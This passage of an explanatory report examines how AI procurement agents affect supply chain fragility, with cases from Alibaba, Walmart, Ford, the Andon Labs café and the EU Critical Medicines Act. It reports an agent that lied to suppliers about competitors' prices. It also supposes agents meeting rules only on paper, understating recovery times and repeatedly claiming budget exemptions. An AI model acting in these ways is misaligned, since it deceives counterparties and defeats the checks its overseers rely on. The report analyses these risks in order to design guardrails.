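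Alibaba estimates that the change removed stock worth 350 million yuan, about 7% of the total, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. If that stock were useful in one serious disruption every twenty years, it would have to prevent a loss of 266 million yuan each time to justify the financing cost alone. Xie and colleagues report no test with a failed supplier, so it is unknown whether the stock would have prevented a loss that large.

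The training simulation could not have taught the policy much about such a failure. It gives each product a fixed delivery time, typically five or seven days, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if real delivery times vary a lot. Alibaba also aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. Ninety days of records for 100,000 products will include some suppliers in trouble, but they will include a port closure or a pandemic only if one has just happened. After shortages during the pandemic, an earlier Alibaba system handled uncertain deliveries, but it needed a separate model for each group of products.

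### Language models that draft orders

Most published systems built on language models leave the last step to a person. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent that produces planning reports for the Chinese retailer JD.com. In November 2026, GrubMarket launched a tool that drafts orders from supplier documents and lets staff review each one, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*.

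Flowr, the supermarket system introduced earlier, divides labour in this way. Its purchasing agent receives stock levels, a seven-day forecast, a supplier list, a budget and maximum order sizes. Its instructions are to rank suppliers by delivery reliability (40% of the score), price (35%) and delivery time (25%), and to look for an alternative if the first choice scores below 0.75 for reliability. It must also mark a product for closer review by the approving manager if the forecast is too uncertain, no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or demand is more than 40% above its four-week average.

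In a sample run worth $30,203, the agent avoided a rice supplier with a reliability score of 0.71 and paid a different supplier 10.9% more. It also flagged an avocado order because a promotion had raised demand by 52%.

The same run exposes a gap in the rules, as none of the three conditions for review concerns dependence on one supplier. The agent bought baby spinach from the only supplier available and noted this in its justification, but did not mark the order for review. It also ordered yoghurt from its milk supplier so that the two could be delivered together, which is sensible for each product but leaves both dependent on the same dairy. A rule that counted suppliers per product would flag the spinach order, and one that added up purchases by supplier would flag the reliance on the dairy.

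In Bandara and colleagues' study, supply chain managers rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5. A companion agent planned delivery routes 16% shorter than those planned manually. Neither figure shows whether shops ran out of food less often, and the study did not measure resilience. High ratings also do little to rule out small over-orders like those in the typhoon game.

### Walmart's negotiating software

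Walmart gave software more freedom over a narrower decision. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt et al., 2022) describes a chatbot from the company Pactum that bargains with smaller suppliers, whose contracts Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate. The contracts covered goods and services not for resale, including shopping trolleys and services for vehicle fleets. The chatbot sought better payment terms and discounts within ranges that Walmart's buyers set.

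In a Canadian pilot with 89 suppliers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64%, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending covered and moved payment terms to an average of 35 days. The later programme in several countries reached agreement with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%. Walmart employees co-wrote the article. The figures measure the buyer's gains, not whether suppliers delivered more reliably afterwards.

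These deals could increase or reduce fragility. A supplier that waits longer for its money has less cash to get through a bad month. But the chatbot could offer concessions in return, such as 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract that Walmart could previously end at once. Longer notice gives a supplier more reason to invest in serving Walmart, which is closer to Deming's advice than to a simple push for lower prices. The choice of goods also limits the damage, because a late delivery of trolleys does not leave stores short of products to sell.

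### How many companies allow it?

Autonomous buying appears less routine than trade coverage can make it sound. *Multi-agent AI systems are taking over supply chain execution* (Daws, 2026) describes supply chain leaders moving from forecasting dashboards to systems that act. But in McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), a survey of nearly 2,000 people, only 23% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10% were scaling them up in any single business function. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in high figures.

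The survey dates from mid-2025 and did not ask whether agents could buy without approval. An agent can be in full use and still need a person to approve every order, so the share of companies that let LLM agents buy on their own was probably well below 10% at the time. It may have grown quickly since. The figure also leaves out older replenishment software, which has long used fixed rules to send routine orders to suppliers automatically. A company with no AI agents could still buy most of its stock this way.

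Software companies are preparing for much wider use. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) tested how well a coordinating system at the software company SAP could direct up to 200 specialised agents, including procurement agents. The agents were simulated, and the researchers state that their results "do not establish production readiness".

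### When people overrule the software

Human approval is useful only if people improve the orders they change. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested this at a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. They compared products for which merchants could overrule the software's stocking decisions with products for which they could not. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

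Overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing but did harm with mature and declining ones, a difference the average does not show. Software has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part. For an old product, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows, so an override mainly adds error.

A supplier failure is like a new product in that the software has seen few or no examples. That is a reason to keep people involved in unusual decisions, but it is an inference, because the experiment measured profit in normal trading. People also do not always recognise which kind of decision they are facing. A merchant whose changes worsen the results for mature parts presumably believes that each change is an improvement.

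People sometimes also correct for costs that the software does not count. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied managers at five supermarkets who regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The ordering software ignored the work of unloading and shelving. Blocking these changes would have saved the managers' time but made deliveries more uneven. The company could instead have included handling costs in the software's objective, which would have kept deliveries steadier without manual changes.

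These results are a reason not to ask a manager to approve every order. A person who reads hundreds of sound orders a day will either approve them without checking or make needless changes. Reviewing only the items Flowr marks is a better use of the manager's attention, provided the conditions for marking cover the dangerous cases.

### Two expensive failures in 2001

Purchasing software caused problems long before language models existed. Nike began using a new planning system from the software company i2 in 2000, and by early 2001 it had ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. Nike put the lost sales at up to $100 million and blamed the system. i2 replied that Nike had customised the software heavily and had not followed i2's advice on introducing it. Koch (2004) reports in *Nike Rebounds* that Nike later stopped using the forecasting module for its short-range shoe planning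 but remained committed to the larger project.

Both explanations can be true. Bad forecasts are common, but these led to a large loss because Nike placed factory orders based on them before it had found the faults. A trial on a few products, like the trials at Amazon and Alibaba, would have exposed the same faults at a fraction of the cost.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory in 2001. It had been known for software that connected it closely to its customers and suppliers. *What Went Wrong at Cisco* (Berinato, 2001) describes forecasts based on years of uninterrupted growth, and order books inflated by customers who had placed duplicate orders during shortages. Cisco's managers maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a sudden fall in demand.

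Narayanan and Raman (2004), in *Aligning Incentives in Supply Chains*, blame incentives for the build-up of parts by Cisco's contract manufacturers. Cisco rewarded them for delivering quickly but did not make them pay for surplus stock. On this view, a different contract would have helped more than better forecasting software. A cost-minimising agent working for one of those manufacturers would have stockpiled too, and probably more thoroughly.

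Cisco's software gave everyone quick access to the same misleading orders. This is relevant to procurement agents because faster data exchange helps only if the orders reflect real need.

### Small mishaps with newer agents

The recent incidents are much smaller. In April 2026 the research company Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of just over $21,000 and instructions to make a profit. The agent arranged permits, hired staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that it also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the café could not sell sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the agent buying 120 eggs for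 a kitchen without a stove.

Andon Labs suspects that the problem arose because old orders dropped out of the limited text the agent could process, leaving it with no record of having placed them. This is a literal case of neglecting the supply line. Alibaba's order-up-to rule would prevent it, because the rule takes the figure for goods on order from warehouse records rather than the model's memory.

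AP also mentions an earlier Andon Labs trial in which an agent running a vending machine business lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. A supplier that discovers such a lie may be slower to help in a shortage, and the agent's accounts would show the discount but not this risk.

Even a perfect ordering rule can produce bad orders if its data is wrong. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Starbucks withdrew an AI tool for counting milk and syrup in its shops after nine months. A shift supervisor said that when the tool overcounted, the shop received too little of a product it was running out of. Other employees told the company that the tool had improved their work. The tool counted stock but did not decide what to buy, so the incident shows how a wrong count can affect deliveries but not how an agent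 makes purchasing decisions.

None of these incidents involved mass cancellations or an agent dropping a company's suppliers. That is only mildly reassuring, because the café was a public experiment whose staff displayed its mistakes, while a manufacturer has no reason to announce that its software cancelled a month's orders. The supplier might not know that software was responsible either, since a cancellation looks the same whether a person or software sent it.

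### Would faster rerouting help?

The main argument that agents reduce fragility is that they could switch suppliers faster than people do. A company may learn within hours that a supplier has stopped, then spend days on calls and approvals before it orders elsewhere. An agent could place the new order at once. Nokia's recovery after the Philips fire suggests that a delay of days can matter.

Advocates often support the argument with an estimate that disruptions cost companies $184 billion a year, but they disagree about what the money represents. *How AI Erased a $184 Billion Supply Chain Blind Spot* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes much of the cost to the delay between finding a problem and fixing it. *Supply chains detect fast, act slow* (Daws, 2026) says most of the money is spent on faster detection. The total does not show how much a quicker response would save under either interpretation.

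Most of the measured evidence for speed comes from simulation. Dhanyamraju and colleagues added a component that sorts incoming events by urgency and combines related ones. It cut urgent events' waiting time by 14% to 75%. With 200 agents to choose from, it also raised the completeness of answers to related events by over 20 percentage points. But the completeness score did not penalise invented or contradictory content, and the test ended once the system produced an answer, so it did not cover the delivery of goods to a factory. Flowr has an agent for detecting late deliveries and other exceptions, but Bandara and colleagues evaluated only the purchasing and route-planning agents.

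The value of speed also depends on what happens after the order. In the earlier example, the emergency foundry cuts the car maker's losses by $30,000 a week once it has started, so an agent that orders three days sooner than a manager saves about $13,000 per failure. With one failure in 33 years, that averages less than $400 a year. Approving the second foundry in advance, so that it could start a week sooner, would save more than twice as much.

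Speed is worth far more if the second foundry has room for only one new customer, because the first buyer to call gets the whole $180,000 benefit and the slower one gets nothing. But the agent doesn't add to the foundry's capacity, so it only determines which of the two plants suffers. If both companies bought the same software, the foundry would receive their urgent orders in the same minute, and neither would have an advantage.

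## Tests of backup suppliers, stock rules and stress tests

An agent can only use spare stock and capacity that already exist, however quickly it reorders. A company could have its agent pay for some in advance, but the company would have to decide which parts to spend the money on. It may buy thousands of parts without knowing how likely any of their suppliers is to fail.

### How Ford's stress test works

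*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a way round this problem that the researchers developed with the car maker Ford. Ford's direct suppliers made parts for it at about 4,400 sites. Its managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of them all would take two or three years and would be obsolete by the end. It would have started by estimating the probability of each failure. The researchers first calculated how much Ford would lose if a site stopped, whatever the cause, and left the probabilities until later.

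The time to recover is how long a failed site would be out of action. The time to survive is how long the company could meet demand without that site. If recovery takes longer than the company can survive, it loses money in the weeks between:

exposure = (time to recover − time to survive) × loss per week

Suppose the car maker's engine block foundry would need eight weeks to recover from a fire. The car maker has two weeks' stock, and each week without blocks costs it $100,000. Its exposure is (8 − 2) × $100,000 = $600,000.

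Ford's version is more elaborate because one part can go into several car models. A program simulates losing each site for its time to recover and searches for the response with the smallest loss, which may involve moving stock, using other suppliers or idling some plants. Suppose the car maker uses 100 blocks a week, half in a model that earns $1,500 per car and half in one that earns $500. If it shares its 200 spare blocks equally between the models, it loses $600,000. If it uses them all in the more profitable model, they last four weeks and the total loss falls to $500,000. The program assumes managers will find the best response, so a company that reacts slowly or badly will lose more than the test predicts.

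### The cheap parts nobody was watching

Of the 4,534 sites in one analysis, 2,773 could have stopped operating without reducing Ford's production, while 408 would have caused very high losses. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 2,600 as the number of sites with any effect, which does not match these figures.) The size of the loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at a site. One of the high-risk parts was a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention because they spent so little on it.

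The stress test found that more than 400 supplier sites in Ford's monitoring programme posed no significant risk, while about 1,500 others deserved more attention. A two-week stoppage at one of those 1,500 sites would have cost Ford between several hundred thousand dollars and $2.5 billion in revenue. Human buyers had judged suppliers' importance by spending, so an agent that made the same mistake would add no new weakness, and an agent that ran the stress test every night would do better than they did.

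The supply of cheap parts can be hard to protect. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that a small customer can't easily make a supplier open a second site, and that a few low-cost manufacturers often dominate the market for such parts. They suggest designing products around standard components, so that the company buys more from each supplier and has more bargaining power. An ordering agent can't redesign products, but it can hold more stock, which is inexpensive for a part like a valve.

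The study, five of whose nine authors worked for Ford, is good evidence that spending is a poor guide to exposure. It does not measure whether Ford lost less in later disruptions, so it is weaker evidence that the test saves money.

### Turning the test into a guardrail

Ford recalculated its exposure as stock levels changed, and its procurement specialists investigated when a figure rose above a set level. A company could run the same check before an agent cuts stock or drops a supplier. The agent could proceed on its own only if the time to survive would still exceed the time to recover by a safety margin, or if the exposure would stay below a limit, and a person would decide all other cases.

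Suppose the exposure limit for engine blocks is $600,000 and the agent proposes to cut stock from two weeks to one. As in the earlier example, this saves $5,000 a year in storage. If the foundry has a 3% chance of failing each year, the cut adds $3,000 to the average yearly loss, so an agent minimising expected cost would make it. But exposure would rise to $700,000, so the guardrail blocks the cut. The company gives up an average of $2,000 a year on this part in return for a smaller loss if the foundry fails.

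The same test can justify cutting stock elsewhere. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found some suppliers whose parts Ford could do without for many weeks, possibly because it held more stock than it needed. An agent could safely look for savings in that stock.

The limit has to apply to total exposure. If the agent could add up to $100,000 of exposure with each decision, it could empty the shelf in two steps. The test should cover whole sites as well as single parts. If one plant makes a different part for each of three car models, and losing any one part would cost $500,000, losing the plant would cost $1.5 million.

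Instead of a limit, the company could add a charge to the agent's objective, say 6 cents a year for every dollar of exposure. Each week's stock costs $5,000 to store and removes $100,000 of exposure, which cuts the charge by $6,000, so the agent would hold the full eight weeks. The charge has the same effect as assuming that the foundry has a 6% chance of failing each year, and it stays fixed, whereas an agent's own estimate might drift towards zero after five years without a failure. But a slightly lower charge can lead the agent to hold no stock for this purpose, as it would at 4 cents, when each week's stock would cut the charge by only $4,000.

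### What protection costs in an ordinary year

The table compares several ways of protecting the engine plant, using the earlier costs. The backup foundry costs $25,000 a year and can supply 60 of the 100 blocks the plant needs each week. With the backup running, two weeks' stock lasts five weeks, because the stock only has to cover the other 40 blocks a week.

| Protection | Cost in a year without a failure | Loss if the foundry is out for 8 weeks | Loss if it is out for 16 weeks |
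|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $800,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Two weeks' stock | $10,000 | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Backup foundry | $25,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Backup and two weeks' stock | $35,000 | $120,000 | $440,000 |
| Eight weeks' stock | $40,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

If the yearly chance of an eight-week failure is 3%, combining the backup supplier with two weeks of stock raises the average yearly cost, including losses, from $24,000 to $38,600. But it cuts the loss in a year with such a failure by 85%.

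Eight weeks' stock removes the loss if the foundry recovers on time. If recovery takes twice as long, the combination loses about half as much as the stock alone, and it costs less. This matters because suppliers may overestimate how quickly they can recover, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn. Philips did so after the fire at its chip plant.

Simulations have often tested trained policies on an easier problem than supplier failure. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (2022), Gijsbrechts and colleagues trained a neural network to divide orders between a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one. The network matched the best standard rules. Both suppliers always deliver in that problem, so the expensive one provides speed rather than a backup. Newer work adds supply disruptions to the training or penalises tail cost, but the tail-cost gains described earlier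 came from tests with jumps in demand.

Those gains are a poor guide to how a policy would perform without its main supplier. A company can find out by running the stress test on the policy itself, removing each supplier in simulation for eight weeks and then for sixteen, and comparing the losses with the policy's ordinary cost. The test can expose weaknesses even if the policy never learned from such failures.

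### Backups that exist only on paper

An agent can obey a rule without providing the protection the rule is meant to provide. If a company requires two approved suppliers for each part, the agent could name two distributors that sell the same manufacturer's chips. It could also choose a second supplier that has no spare capacity and give it one token order a year. The agent could do either without intending to cheat, because an agent that minimises cost will tend to find the cheapest way to satisfy a rule.

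The figures in a stress test can have the same problem. If the agent enters a recovery time of two weeks instead of eight, the engine plant's calculated exposure falls from $600,000 to zero, and the agent may cut stock elsewhere. An LLM agent might enter the shorter time because it accepted the supplier's estimate. Someone other than the agent should therefore set the recovery times, and the company should occasionally place a real order with the backup supplier to see how much it can deliver.

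A genuine backup may also be shared with other companies. Suppose three car makers buy from the same foundry and all name the same backup, which can make 60 extra blocks a week. If the foundry fails, each car maker gets 20 blocks a week instead of 60. With two weeks' stock, each loses $440,000 rather than the $120,000 its own stress test predicted. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that when a supplier fails, several companies may compete for the same backups, and that their model could be extended to cover this. To use that extension, a car maker would need to know what the backup had promised to other customers, or have a contract that reserved capacity.

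Main and backup foundries may also buy their iron from the same smelter, and a test that removes one foundry at a time will miss this. Ford knew much less about its suppliers' suppliers than about its direct suppliers, partly because the direct suppliers were reluctant to share the information. A company that runs the stress test first can fill this gap more easily by concentrating its questions on the sites whose loss would do the most damage, which at Ford would have been about one site in eleven.

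### When everyone fills the shelves at once

Minimum-stock rules are simpler to check, but they can cause the surges in orders that they are supposed to guard against. Suppose a hundred car makers each use 1,000 valves a week, and the valve industry can make 110,000 a week. A new rule requires every car maker to hold two more weeks' stock. If their agents all complied immediately, they would order 300,000 valves in one week, and the industry would need twenty weeks to make the extra 200,000 on top of its usual orders. A car maker with a real shortage would have to wait behind those orders. If the rule took effect gradually over forty weeks, orders would rise to only 105,000 a week, which the industry could meet.

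The wording of the rule also affects later orders. Suppose a buyer with a two-week lead time forecasts demand from a five-week average. Under the formula from Chen and colleagues, its bullwhip ratio is 2.12. If it must also hold eight weeks of forecast demand as a minimum, its target becomes ten weeks of forecast demand instead of two:

bullwhip ratio = 1 + 2 × 10/5 + 2 × (10/5)² = 13

Every change in the forecast now moves the target five times as far. If the minimum is instead a fixed number of valves that is rarely revised, the ratio stays at 2.12 between revisions. Two rules that require the same average stock can therefore have very different effects on suppliers.

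A company also has to be able to use the stock. An agent told never to let stock fall below four weeks' supply might refuse to release valves when the supplier failed, or try to buy more just when they were scarcest. The company should specify who can waive the minimum and when. It should also hold the stock where it is most needed, since in the typhoon game retailers and wholesalers built buffers that drained stock from the importer, which needed it most.

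### When should governments pay for resilience?

If companies ignore the losses their failures cause to others, a government could subsidise backup suppliers. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, examine when this would help. In their model, each company makes its own version of a consumer product from one critical input. It can buy the input from a cheaper but riskier foreign supplier, a safer domestic one, or more than one. It pays a fixed cost for each new supplier relationship. A relationship can fail on its own, or a shock can stop all suppliers in a country.

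Three effects make a company's interests differ from society's. The company captures only part of the benefit customers get from being able to buy its product, so it spends too little on backups. But when it keeps producing while rivals can't, some of its profit comes from customers it takes from other companies that are still producing, which gives it a reason to spend too much. Finally, companies charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them even in normal times.

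Suppose a backup supplier costs $25,000 a year and raises a company's expected profit, before that cost, by $30,000, of which $20,000 comes at the expense of rivals. Customers gain $5,000. The company buys the backup, but the total benefit is $15,000 (30,000 − 20,000 + 5,000), so society loses $10,000. If none of the added profit came from rivals, the total benefit would be $35,000 and the backup would be worth its cost.

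The best policy depends on how customers respond to prices. If they are equally sensitive at every price, the first two effects cancel out, and a subsidy for diversification helps because it partly corrects for high prices. But for many consumer goods, customers become more sensitive as the price rises. Grossman and colleagues find that companies may then diversify too much, and that a government may want to discourage diversification.

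Their results do not automatically favour domestic suppliers either. If foreign suppliers are riskier but cost nearly as much as domestic ones, the best policy can encourage companies to buy abroad. If the risks are similar but foreign suppliers are much cheaper, a tax on foreign purchases or a subsidy for domestic ones may be justified.

The model has no long chain of companies that depend on one another, so it leaves out cascades. It applies better to competing makers of consumer goods than to a supplier of engine valves. It also suggests that a procurement agent maximising its own company's profit could buy too much protection as well as too little.

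### Europe's rules for critical medicines

The European Union is using public purchasing rules to reduce its dependence on a few suppliers of medicines such as antibiotics and insulin. In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Critical Medicines Act by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026).

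The June 2026 compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires public buyers of critical medicines to include "resilience requirements" in their tenders. These requirements must encourage more than one source of active ingredients and reward reliable suppliers, and may cover stock and punctual delivery. Buyers can put them in the rules on who may bid, the product specification, the scoring of bids or the contract. Where appropriate, buyers must also consider splitting the contract between several winners, whereas American states have awarded exclusive contracts for infant formula.

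The Act applies to public buyers whether or not they use software. A hospital whose only instruction to a procurement agent was to find the lowest price would break the rules unless the specification or the contract already included the requirements.

For medicines whose supply depends heavily on one or a few countries outside the EU, buyers must also favour European production. One option is to reserve at least half of a contract's volume for medicines made in the EU with active ingredients made there. If only one European plant makes the medicine, this could replace dependence on those countries with dependence on that plant. According to the text, relying on a single supplier is a threat wherever that supplier is.

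The Act also addresses the danger of uncoordinated stock rules. Some EU countries require companies to hold emergency stocks of medicines, which can leave other countries short. The Act requires countries to avoid harming one another in this way, including through the timing of new requirements, and to tell one another what they plan. If a country still can't obtain a medicine after asking the others for help, an EU group may invite those countries to consider suspending their stock requirements.

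No purchase has yet tested these rules, because they will apply only to tenders launched after the EU publishes its first list of critical medicines under a separate package of pharmaceutical laws. That package enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The European Commission's first evaluation is due five years after the Act begins to apply.

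In exceptional cases, a buyer may set aside the resilience requirements if they would lead to disproportionate costs, and it may presume that a bid is too expensive if it exceeds a budget fixed before the tender. An agent that set each budget at last year's lowest price could claim this exemption repeatedly, complying with the rules without making supply more resilient. The Council of the EU's text requires a written justification that others can verify, so an inspector would need to check how the agent set the budget as well as whether the bids exceeded it.
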